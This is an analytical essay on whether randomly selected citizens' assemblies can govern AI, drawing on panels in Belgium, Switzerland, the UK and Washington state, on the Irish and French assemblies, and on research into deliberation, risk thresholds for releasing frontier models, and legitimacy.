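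The assembly's membership came very close to its targets. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that half the members were women, 36 came from China or India, and 32 had never been to school or had left before they were 12. Hardly any international body has a membership like this, and the UN's scientific panel on AI does not.

Local recruitment was much less random. Some hosts picked friends, former colleagues or relatives of people they knew, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation. Covid restrictions ruled out door-knocking in many places. A host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers, and hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to invite random people to a political event. Curato and colleagues suggest that in a close-knit community it may be impossible to recruit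 someone the host doesn't know. That is a reasonable defence of the hosts, but it means the quotas hid a good deal of selection by personal connection. Curato chaired an advisory committee for the assembly, so the evaluation isn't fully independent, though it describes these problems openly.

The first lottery also covered only 49 countries, none of them a Pacific island state, though several of those states could lose much of their land to rising seas. Fiji, for example, has about 0.011% of the world's population, so 100 random points would miss it about 99% of the time. The organisers hope to hold an assembly of 1,000 one day, but that would still miss Fiji about 89% of the time. Reserving seats is the only reliable way to include the worst-affected places, but it means people no longer have equal chances of being chosen. An AI assembly would face the same choice about groups such as the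 Kenyan workers who label training data.

The assembly also came close to meeting its quota for attitudes to climate change. The target was for 33% of members not to regard it as a global crisis, and the actual share was 32%. But selecting people who hold a view doesn't guarantee that they will express it. Curato and colleagues heard no climate denial in the discussions they studied, and little or no criticism of economic growth. The question used for the quota may partly explain this, since a person can accept the science and still not call climate change a crisis. The evaluators also point to the experts who framed the evidence, and to members who treated facilitators as teachers. Because English was the common language, many members spoke through interpreters, whose quality varied.

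Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, ran interviews and workshops in mid-2024 on how to involve citizens worldwide in deliberation about AI. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out a range of options, including a stand-alone global assembly and a series of dialogues held in different parts of the world. Local dialogues would let people speak their own language and let organisers use recruitment methods that are safe and familiar there. Someone would then have to combine the results, and a summary written centrally could leave out the disagreements that made it worth consulting people in many countries. Members of a single assembly could discuss those disagreements directly, but with 100 seats, each member would represent about 80 million people.

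## Can randomly chosen citizens judge questions about AI?

Most members of a citizens' assembly on AI arrive knowing little about the subject, so organisers have to teach them before asking for their judgement. Assemblies have coped with other technical subjects, including mitochondrial donation in Australia, which uses a donor's DNA to prevent inherited disease. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* reports that over 1,000 deliberative assemblies have been held worldwide, but only a few have dealt with AI.

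### From the first briefing to the final vote

An assembly usually begins with an introduction to the subject. Members then question experts, meet in small groups to discuss what they have heard, draft recommendations and vote on them. Each group has a facilitator, who keeps the discussion moving and draws in quiet members but isn't supposed to offer opinions.

The Swiss assembly of November 2025 took four days. On the first day, members agreed on ground rules, heard a talk on how AI works and met two members of parliament. On the second, they questioned more experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups of issues. On the third, they cut these to five and wrote objectives for each. On the last day, they drafted proposals, voted where they disagreed, and corrected the wording together on a large screen.

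The organisers of Belgium's 2024 citizens' panel deliberately began without explaining how AI works, because they saw the members' expertise as "social and human, not technological", according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's report *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). Members tried 15 AI applications and said what they thought and felt about them, and experts answered their questions the next day. On the final weekend, members voted separately on nine messages, and almost everyone supported all of them.

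The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people fill in a questionnaire, read a balanced briefing, talk in small groups and question competing experts. They then fill in the same questionnaire again in private. There is no joint vote, so nobody has to go along with the group, but participants can only judge proposals that somebody else has written.

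### What the AI panels recommended

The table leaves out forums run by AI companies.

| Panel | Organiser | Members and time | Task | Main recommendations | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | Connected by Data | 11 people, most of a week | Follow public events held around the government's AI Safety Summit, and respond | A global body to govern AI; a central role for citizens in UK decisions; help for workers | Members worked with a research project on public attitudes |
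| Belgium, 2024 | Foreign ministry | 60 people, six days | Say how AI should develop in Europe and what to focus on for five years | Treat deepfakes as high risk; support several European AI firms; involve humans throughout important decisions | Presentation to Belgian and EU officials in May 2024 |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | EPFL AI Center and University of Geneva | 40 people, four days | Pick the most important issues and propose responses | A federal AI office; a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses; a label for human-made work | Published report in February 2026 |
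| Snohomish County, Washington, 2026 | The county, with the National Civic League | 29 people, about 40 hours | Say how the county administration should use AI | No decisions on rights or benefits by AI alone; disclosure of AI use; pilot projects first | Presentation to the county council in July 2026 |

The three larger panels all wanted people to stay responsible for important decisions, the public to know when it is dealing with AI, and those who will work with AI to be trained. None wanted to ban AI. Most AI companies could accept these positions, which may be why members found it easy to agree on them.

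The Belgian panel had much more trouble with the question of who should control AI. Members called monopolies unsustainable and a possible danger to democracy, but they admitted that they hadn't fully developed their position and proposed a separate citizens' panel on the subject. Two members doubted that they knew enough to include the subject at all.

None of the panels produced detailed recommendations on the risks that frontier developers test for, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This is most striking in the Swiss case, because the organisers' own survey of 734 residents found that 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were that worried about job losses. The assembly's proposals dealt with jobs, copyright and cybercrime, but none was specifically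 about losing control of AI. The closest was a general call in the preamble, under the heading "AI, good servant, bad master", to limit how far AI can make decisions on its own.

The Belgian panel wanted international agreements on AI and cited existing ones on nuclear weapons and landmines. It wanted the AI agreements to prioritize ethics (including the use of AI in war), climate and social justice. The People's Panel shadowed a summit on frontier AI, but its recommendations were about who should govern AI rather than which models were too dangerous to release. UKAIRS, a British AI research forum, describes the panel's later work with the Public Voices in AI project.

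Snohomish County's assembly had a narrower task. Press reports about local officials using ChatGPT prompted it, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, a sympathetic account from a German group that campaigns for more citizen participation. One of the experts, Al Hleileh, who runs a government technology company, was surprised when members asked what happens to their data if someone buys the supplier, and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a permit decision. Those are good questions, and Hleileh said people in the trade don't usually ask them. But someone who can ask them about permit software won't necessarily be able to judge a test for biological weapons.

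Academic juries have mostly covered everyday uses of AI too. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered whether AI should distribute electricity during brownouts. In March 2026, a one-day stakeholder assembly in Edinburgh discussed AI skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. Its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance and universities as well as the wider public. They called for a standing citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

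### Learning and changes of opinion

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and end of the panel. Members rated each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement, in brief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

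Members became more comfortable with AI, but it is less clear that they became better informed. The employment score is odd because their own report warned that AI could raise unemployment, cut pay and threaten many professions. The panel also had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without taking part, so some of the change could have come from members using ChatGPT at home that spring. Members of the Swiss assembly also reported a more favourable view of AI by the end, but the organisers had no control group either.

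Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a deliberative poll by Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues on whether Norway's public sector should use AI to help place refugees, get people into work and decide on parole. Participants in this poll also became more supportive overall after they learned about these uses. The poll had a control group, which makes it unlikely that outside news caused the change. The control group can't show that the briefing was fair, because a one-sided briefing would also have produced a difference between participants and the control group.

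America in One Room, which Fishkin and colleagues held in Texas in 2019, is the best-known test of how far deliberation can change opinion. Over a long weekend, 523 registered voters discussed immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, while a control group of 844 only answered the surveys. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Each party's supporters also felt more than 10 points warmer towards the other's on a 100-point scale. A follow-up found that participants still differed from the control group a year later in political engagement and in how they voted.

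These shifts are huge for political persuasion, but deliberation doesn't always change opinions this much. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Cynthia Farrar and colleagues had people around New Haven, Connecticut, discuss two local issues. Opinions barely moved on expanding the airport, a familiar controversy, but moved much more on sharing tax revenue between towns, which few people had thought about. Rules for frontier AI are more like the tax question, because most people have given them little thought. An assembly could therefore teach its members a lot, but they would also be more easily swayed by whatever the organisers chose to tell them.

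The lab behind these polls, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, held another in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which covers algorithms that make or inform decisions about people but not generative AI. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the poll, which had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups. The Colorado group is too small to show much about opinion in the state.

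Members learn some things only superficially. The Belgian panel cited a forecast that 7% of jobs would disappear and attributed it to the International Monetary Fund, but the figure appears to come from a Goldman Sachs estimate for the United States. The panel also recommended labels for AI-generated images, although the AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved a month earlier, already required them for most deepfakes. Neither mistake is serious, and elected politicians make worse ones, but both remained after a final weekend that included a session for expert feedback. An independent fact-checker could have caught them without changing the members' opinions.

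### Framing, witnesses and safeguards

Organisers influence an assembly before anyone speaks, because they choose its subject and usually write its question. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, ran the Belgian panel and chose AI as its theme. Members could pick topics within that theme. But the panel's three official questions covered how AI should develop in Europe, what its risks and opportunities were, and what Europe should focus on, not whether companies should build more powerful AI at all.

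Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended every session, give the fullest criticism in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The panel heard from more than 40 experts, mostly academics, consultants and people from industry, but none from trade unions or digital rights groups. The suggested reading included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. When a member pointed out that a discussion of AI in war had left out Israel, a moderator cut the member off, although the expert later took up the point. Organisers also changed the experts for the last weekend because they thought members had been too negative about AI. This is the most damaging detail because it means the organisers had a result in mind, and it also makes the jump in trust harder to interpret.

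Petit and Oleart call the panel "citizenwashing", meaning that it gave public approval to policies big technology companies had already shaped. The panel's conclusions support this only in part. Members did ask for much more investment in European AI, which suited Belgium's plans for its EU presidency. But they also attacked monopolies, considered a universal basic income and wanted financial penalties for AI uses that do too little good to justify their environmental harm. In a press release published by Press Club Brussels, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the organisers admitted that members' concerns were still some distance from the AI Act, which suggests that the panel did more than applaud it.

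The same researchers have a stronger case against the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds. The Commission asked 150 people what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which took for granted that someone should develop them. Members watched a promotional video from Renault without hearing an alternative view, and an improv comedy troupe answered their questions alongside the experts. One member was still asking what the metaverse was on the last weekend. Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation.

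A conflict of interest can also arise without any obvious manipulation. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the Swiss assembly's main introduction to AI, including a part on Swiss initiatives. The assembly proposed long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL among the institutions to benefit. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but their ratings can't establish whether it taught them fairly. They might have made the same proposal anyway, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. But an organisation that stands to gain from an assembly's recommendations shouldn't also be its main teacher.

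Experts can steer an assembly even when they are trying to help it. Ter-Minassian notes that members of the French climate convention sometimes felt pushed by experts, especially when the advice went against the members' priorities. Activists also lobbied members near the venue. An assembly on frontier AI would attract better-funded lobbyists, so it would probably need a public record of who contacts its members.

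The usual safeguard is an oversight board that checks the question, the briefing and the list of witnesses. Belgium had one, which met four times. But the board also had to promote the panel, which conflicted with its job of finding the panel's faults. An assembly on AI could do better by giving board seats to groups that disagree, such as a frontier developer, a trade union, a civil liberties group and researchers who want to pause development. If these groups couldn't agree on a passage in the briefing, assembly members could read both versions.

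Members can also choose witnesses themselves. They don't know whom to ask at the start, so the board could pick the first few witnesses and let members choose the later ones, with help finding critics of earlier speakers. Each witness should have to say who pays them. The organisers would still have some influence, because somebody has to decide how long the assembly lasts and what counts as off topic. Letting members add a question of their own, including whether to build the technology, would at least open the most important assumption to discussion.

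### Who speaks, and whether groups become more extreme

Even on a demographically balanced panel, some members can speak much less than others. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker recorded 94 groups of five people who had to agree on how to distribute money. When groups decided by majority rule, women who were outnumbered spoke much less than men. When the decision had to be unanimous, the gap disappeared, presumably because the men needed the women's agreement. The groups had no facilitators, so the study is better evidence about voting rules than about assemblies with good facilitation.

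People may also hold back because they lack confidence. One Belgian member agreed with the final message but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate. Organisers had tried to prevent this by letting everyone speak their own language, arranging childcare, and hiring facilitators who were used to mixed groups. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) reports on an EU project that calls for assemblies to consider how several kinds of disadvantage can combine in one person. Assemblies could start by recording how long each member speaks and publishing the totals by sex, age and education. A facilitator who saw the figures after the first day could change the groups for the second.

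Discussion can also push a group towards an extreme. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado with small groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. But the researchers had put like-minded people together and given them no balanced briefing.

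Assemblies mix people on purpose, and this seems to help. *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Robert Luskin and colleagues, examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. It found no regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or to move towards the views of their more privileged members. Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling, co-wrote the paper, but the sample is large and the result fits America in One Room, where the two parties moved closer together. The finding may not apply to assemblies that have to write joint recommendations, because their members face more pressure to agree.

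### How much risk is acceptable before a release?

Supporters of assemblies usually answer doubts about expertise by dividing the work between experts and citizens. DemocracyNext, in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, argues that experts should say what is possible and the public should deliberate on what is desirable. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, likewise argues that assemblies suit questions about values and acceptable risk, which don't require members to diagnose a technical failure. Jonathan Moskovic, who sat on the Belgian oversight committee, was more confident, telling Wetherall-Grujić (2024) in *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* that democracy should assume that "nothing is too complex for citizens to have a say on". Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a global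 assembly, independent of companies and governments, to slow the development of dangerously powerful AI.

Under this division, an assembly seems ideally suited to setting the acceptable risk of releasing a frontier model. Regulators already set such limits in other industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. An assembly could decide whether AI should meet the same limit or a stricter one, and engineers could then estimate whether a model meets it.

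The difficulty starts when the engineers disagree. Suppose an assembly adopts the British limit, and three engineers estimate a new model's yearly chance of causing such a disaster at one in 50,000, one in 10,000 and one in 500. Nobody can check the estimates against experience, because no such disaster has happened.

| Rule for combining the estimates | Resulting risk per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
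| Take the middle one | 1 in 10,000 | Release |
| Take the average | About 1 in 1,400 | Block |
| Take the highest | 1 in 500 | Block |

The assembly has set its limit and the experts have given their numbers, but neither group has chosen a rule for what to do when the experts disagree. Statisticians can explain how each rule behaves, but how cautious to be is partly a value judgement, so the assembly should choose the rule as well as the limit.

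It would also have to say whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole industry. If twenty models each carried a one in 5,000 chance of disaster a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about one in 250 a year. A limit that sounds strict for one model could therefore allow much more risk across the industry. Members might also want to set a higher limit for a model with large benefits, but this could be hard to apply because the same model could speed up medical research and write advertisements.

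There is some evidence that citizens can weigh trade-offs in the design of AI systems. In 2019 two English juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions, if it couldn't be both. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) that jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For screening job applicants and choosing offenders for rehabilitation, they thought explanations mattered at least as much. Jurors didn't need to know how to build the systems to see why a rejected applicant might want a reason and a stroke patient might care more about the right treatment. But the organisers had told them how accurate each system was, and experts dispute such figures for frontier models.

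Citizens may also doubt the experts' numbers. In 2016 a jury of about 350 South Australians considered whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste, which an official inquiry had found could be safe and very profitable. Two-thirds of the jury rejected the idea under any circumstances. They objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented, which is a question of values, but they also doubted the profit forecasts and the government's ability to manage the project. Engineers often assume in their estimates that an institution will keep its promises for decades, and ordinary people have reason to ask whether it will, though supporters of the scheme could say that the jury had strayed outside its competence.

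The same problem would arise with AI. A developer's estimate of the risk may assume that its security will hold, that its staff will report problems and that nobody will later remove the safeguards to match a competitor. Members of an assembly are entitled to doubt those assumptions, and to ask for a lower limit if they do. They shouldn't decide whether a test for biological weapons works, but they need independent experts to tell them how often such tests have been wrong. The Swiss members had four days for all of AI and the Belgians six, which would be very little time even for this one question.

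## Do governments and voters accept what assemblies recommend?

An assembly can set a sensible limit on risk and still have no effect, because most assemblies only advise and somebody else decides what becomes law. In Ireland, voters often decide. They approved one constitutional change that an assembly had recommended and rejected two that followed another assembly's work. In France, the president and parliament decided, although the president had promised to forward an assembly's proposals unchanged.

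### Ireland's vote on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It gave a fetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman, which made abortion illegal unless her life was at risk. Only another referendum could remove it, and politicians of every party had been reluctant to address the subject, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum*. In 2016 parliament gave the question to a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen voters, chaired by a Supreme Court judge.

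Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends hearing from doctors and lawyers, according to the Council of Europe. In April 2017, 64% of them voted for access to abortion on request, according to The University Times' *Citizens Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access* (2017). The Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" that had abandoned any pretence of balance, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. A committee from both houses of parliament reviewed the findings and recommended a referendum, and on 25 May 2018 voters removed the Eighth Amendment by 66.4% to 33.6%.

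The two majorities are similar partly by coincidence. The assembly's 64% vote was on abortion on request, while the referendum was on whether to remove the ban. On that narrower question the assembly was further from the public, since 87% of its members had voted against keeping the amendment as it was. But voters knew that the government planned to allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

The assembly's effect is also hard to separate from other causes. Campaigners had worked against the ban for decades, and many people had turned against it in 2012, when Savita Halappanavar died after a hospital refused to end her pregnancy during a miscarriage. Vrydagh (2023) warns against crediting any large policy change to a mini-public alone and names Ireland's mini-publics as cases to reconsider. The assembly probably helped most by showing nervous politicians that ordinary people would go further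 than expected. It may also have affected the wording. The parliamentary committee wanted to delete the amendment, but the government followed the assembly and replaced it with a clause letting parliament make abortion law, although the attorney general's advice also supported that approach.

*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites a survey in which about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly and around half could identify its main features, such as random selection.

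### France's "without filter" promise

President Emmanuel Macron created the Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests over a planned rise in the carbon tax and other measures. Its 150 members had to find fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), whose paper *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* draws on the work of researchers who sat in on the sessions, describe a bargain in which Macron would send the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, parliament or the government if members wrote them precisely enough to become law. Six legal experts helped with the drafting.

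The assembly took nine months and cost €6.7 million. Members approved 149 measures, nearly all with at least 85% support. They rejected a 28-hour working week, which many thought unrealistic. They also voted against putting their technical measures to a referendum, so the public never decided on them directly.

A week later Macron accepted 146 of the measures and vetoed three: a 4% tax on company dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the constitution's preamble. The vetoes openly broke his promise, but most of the filtering came later. The government rewrote many of the proposals as a single bill, to which members of the National Assembly proposed more than 7,000 amendments. The convention wanted severe environmental destruction, or "ecocide", to be a crime, but the government made it a lesser offence. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution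 never took place because Macron couldn't get the necessary support in parliament. The government estimated that its measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target, but its independent climate council thought the true figure was lower.

Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, treats the episode as a warning about promises a state can't keep. Macron could choose what to put before parliament, but a French president can't make parliament pass a bill unchanged.

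Sources disagree on how many of the assemblies' proposals France adopted. Natura Sciences (2021) reported the government's figures. *What to learn from three French Citizens’ Assemblies?* gives a count by Bourdeaud and Ollivier, who are activists for democratic reform. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) has the newest figures.

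| Who counted | Done | Changed, or under way | Rejected or not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| French government, February 2021 | 75 measures | 71 measures | 3 measures |
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Bourdeaud and Ollivier | 15 measures (10%) | Not given | Not given |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The government's 75 and 71 add up to 146, which is every measure Macron hadn't vetoed, so its count has no category for proposals that officials dropped or gutted after the vetoes. Courant counted a month before parliament passed the climate law, whereas Averchenkova and colleagues could include four more years of decisions. Their count is probably the best available, though the European Climate Foundation commissioned it, and Laurence Tubiana co-chaired the committee that ran the convention while she was the foundation's chief executive. The totals also depend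 heavily on what qualifies as "changed". The new ecocide offence could count as under way, adopted in modified form or rejected by the government.

In February 2021, before the law passed, members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10, and gave it 2.5 when asked whether it would allow France to meet the emissions target fairly. About 20 of the 96 people who answered the first question gave a zero, and they seem to have done the same on many individual measures regardless of what the government had done about them. Excluding those protest votes would raise the average only to about 4.2. Yet the members gave 7.7 to the idea that citizens' assemblies can improve democracy.

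The wider public's views were less clear. Giraudet and colleagues report surveys of about 1,000 people each, in which every measure proposed for a referendum had over 65% support. In the second survey, only 28% trusted randomly chosen citizens to deliberate productively on complex issues, but 63% wanted a permanent assembly of 150 such citizens with a veto over parliament's laws. Presumably, some respondents wanted a check on politicians even though they doubted that randomly chosen citizens would deliberate well.

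### Ireland's 2024 referendums

Another Irish assembly, also with 99 randomly chosen members, made 45 recommendations on gender equality in 2021. Two of them concerned old-fashioned parts of the constitution, one that based the family on marriage and another that referred to a mother's "duties in the home". The government put amendments on both to a referendum on 8 March 2024.

The assembly had asked for a clause obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community, according to I-CONnect's *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland*. The government's version covered only care within families and said the state would "strive" to support it. Seána Glennon, the legal scholar who wrote the article, thinks officials weakened the clause so that nobody could enforce it in court. The assembly also wanted protection for the family that wasn't limited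 to marriage. The government extended it to "other durable relationships". This phrase differed from the parliamentary committee's advice, and critics called it confusing, according to JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024).

Every party in parliament except the small, socially conservative Aontú supported the changes, as International IDEA's *Ireland* (2024) notes, and most forecasts were that they would pass. But 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment, on a turnout of 44.4%.

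The care result is weak evidence about support for the assembly's proposal, because people voted on the government's text instead of the assembly's clause. Some voted no because the government's text offered carers too little, and others because they wanted no change. The family result is a bigger problem for supporters of assemblies, because two-thirds of voters rejected an amendment that did in substance what the assembly had asked for, though the vague word "durable" may have reduced support.

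The preparation was also much worse than in 2018. The political scientist Jane Suiter, quoted in Bürgerrat's *“No” in referendums on gender equality*, says the assembly got too little attention because it met online during the pandemic. CIVICUS's *The referendums failed because the government overlooked the need to engage* adds that the government left about six weeks to explain its wording. Almost three years had passed since the assembly reported, so few voters could have remembered why it wanted the changes, and the government did little to remind them.

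### What a count of adopted proposals leaves out

International findings on how often authorities act on recommendations seem to contradict one another. In an OECD review, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found implementation data for 55 deliberations. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those cases and none in 11%. But Giraudet and colleagues, summarising research on nearly 200 mini-publics, conclude that most have had little effect and that politicians pick the recommendations they like.

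Missing data may explain part of the gap, since a government that ignored its assembly has little reason to publish a progress report. The larger problem is that a proposal can count as adopted even if the assembly made no difference to it.

Suppose an assembly on AI makes eleven recommendations. Ten are for measures the ministry had already planned, such as staff training and labels on AI-generated images. The eleventh is to block the release of any model above a certain level of risk. If the ministry adopts the ten and rejects the eleventh, uptake is 91%, even though the assembly has changed nothing. If a second assembly made only two recommendations, and persuaded the ministry to block risky models but not to adopt the other, uptake would be 50%.

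Joan Font and colleagues found this kind of selection when they followed 571 proposals from local participation schemes in Spain (*Cherry-Picking Participation*, 2018). Authorities were more likely to carry out a proposal if it was cheap and didn't challenge existing policy. Many of the schemes weren't mini-publics, but Averchenkova and colleagues found a similar pattern among French ministers, who favoured recommendations for incentives over those for regulation. Nearly all of an AI regulator's most important recommendations would be for regulation.

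The share of recommendations adopted also depends on how members divide up their ideas. The French convention voted on its 149 measures in blocks of between one and 13, so a government could adopt a dozen small measures from one block, reject a large one from another and still report a high adoption rate. Recommendations differ in importance, and Ireland's on abortion mattered more than most assemblies' entire lists.

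Low scores can also understate an assembly's influence. Averchenkova and colleagues point out that several French proposals weren't part of political debate before the convention, and an idea that a government rejects this year may be in a party's manifesto five years later. To measure influence, a researcher has to compare what the government did with what it had planned before the assembly met. That takes much longer than counting, which is presumably why few people do it.

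### Lafont's objection to "blind deference"

A government might be wrong to adopt everything an assembly recommends. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that people in a democracy should be able to endorse, on reflection, the laws they live under. Letting an assembly decide for them skips that reflection.

Suppose an assembly of 150 votes 90 to 60 to allow a certain kind of AI model, and a woman who wasn't a member disagrees. Supporters ask her to defer to the members because they are people like her who had time to study the question. But studying it changed the members' opinions, so they no longer think as people like her do. She also can't assume the evidence would have changed her mind in the same direction, because 60 members heard it and voted no. She didn't choose any of the members for their values and can't remove them. Lafont calls what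 supporters ask of her blind deference. Voters defer to politicians too, but they can pick one who shares their outlook and vote that person out later.

The argument is strong against an assembly with the final say but weaker against one that only advises, since elected politicians can overrule it and voters can punish them for the result. An assembly can also make deference less blind by publishing its evidence and the reasons on both sides, which would let the woman see why 60 members agreed with her. She has hardly more control over an appointed commissioner with a fixed term than over an assembly, so anyone who finds Lafont's objection decisive should also be uneasy about many ordinary regulators.

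Lafont would keep assemblies but have them challenge existing laws and start public debates that everyone can join. Ireland's abortion referendum comes close to this, because the assembly made a case and the voters then decided for themselves. But the United States has never held a national referendum, and no country could hold one before every release of a frontier model.

### Can a lottery replace an election?

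Some supporters of lotteries want assemblies to do more than advise. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposed in *Against Elections* (2014) that panels chosen by lottery, each dealing with a single area of policy, should make the laws. Guerrero argues that elections control politicians only when voters know what the politicians are doing. On technical subjects, of which AI licensing would be a good example, voters seldom know, and organised industries get their way.

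Landemore adds in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections exclude people too. Nearly anyone may stand for office, but voters tend to choose candidates who are confident, well connected and able to raise money. A lottery gives a shy care worker the same chance of holding power as a lawyer, and Landemore and Guerrero both regard equal chances as a form of political equality.

Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick doubt this in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2021). They argue that elections let voters screen candidates and give the winners a reason to serve voters well, and that a lottery does neither. In *Against Lottocracy* (2021), Lachlan Umbers objects that a lottery would damage political equality, because the few people it picks would hold power over everyone else.

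Landemore is right that elections keep most people out of office. But people who will never hold office can still vote against a government that licenses a dangerous model. The reply so far addresses who holds power, but not how others could remove them.

Equal chances of serving also do less for political equality than they seem to. If the United States drew 150 new members a year from about 260 million adults, a person's chance of serving at some point in 60 years would be roughly one in 29,000. Guerrero could fairly answer that a single vote almost never decides a national election either. But equal chances can't be enough for political equality, because a lottery to choose a dictator would also provide them. Guerrero's panels are far better than that because they have many members, limited terms and a duty to hear evidence. Much of the argument depends on those features, and an elected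 body could have most of them.

Landa and Pevnick's point about incentives applies to both elected representatives and panel members. An elected member of Congress has reason to please both voters and the AI investors who fund campaigns. A panel member needs no campaign money but doesn't answer to voters either, and might hope for a job at an AI company afterwards. No modern country has chosen its national legislature by lottery, so Guerrero's claim that the members would be harder to capture remains a prediction. That is a good reason to try such panels alongside elected bodies rather than in place of them.

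### Would people on the losing side accept the result?

Surveys can show whether people would defer to an assembly, though not whether they should. The hardest test is how people react when an assembly recommends something they oppose, since those who get the outcome they want tend to accept almost any procedure.

Germann and colleagues ran that test on 1,309 Irish adults in the winter of 2020–21. Each person said whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, then read an invented story in which the decision went against them. The researchers randomly varied the assembly's role and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision. Some versions had no assembly, in some an assembly had taken the person's side and been overruled, and in others it had recommended the result the person disliked. People then rated the fairness of the process and their willingness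 to accept the decision from 0 to 10.

| Feature of the process | Effect on fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, recommendation followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly, recommendation overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

An assembly made losing easier to accept, but mainly when the decision-maker followed its advice. A referendum made losing even easier to accept, although the participants lost that too. Whether politicians or voters overruled the assembly made no clear difference.

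Holding an assembly raised ratings among people who distrusted politicians, while ratings from those who trusted politicians stayed much the same. This is encouraging for AI policy, where a regulator would need the cooperation of people who think the government works for the technology companies. Only about 40% of participants could remember exactly how the decision in the story was made, but the results were similar among those who could.

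In a Belgian experiment on transport spending with 3,102 respondents, support rose when the government adopted all of an assembly's recommendations. When it adopted none, support was lower than if there had been no assembly. In the Irish experiment, overruling the assembly did no harm. Neither experiment tested what happens when a government repeatedly ignores assemblies.

People also care who the members are. In a second Irish experiment, with 1,308 people, an assembly that mirrored the population raised fairness ratings among people on the losing side by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain fell by about half when the other side's supporters were over-represented by five percentage points, and disappeared at 20 points. An assembly on AI recruited without a quota on attitudes to AI could easily over-represent one side by five points.

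Choosing members by lottery may matter less than its supporters hope. Jacobs and Kaufmann, in *The right kind of participation?*, found that people saw a decision as more legitimate when a mini-public was involved than when the public had no part, but no more legitimate than when anyone could choose to join.

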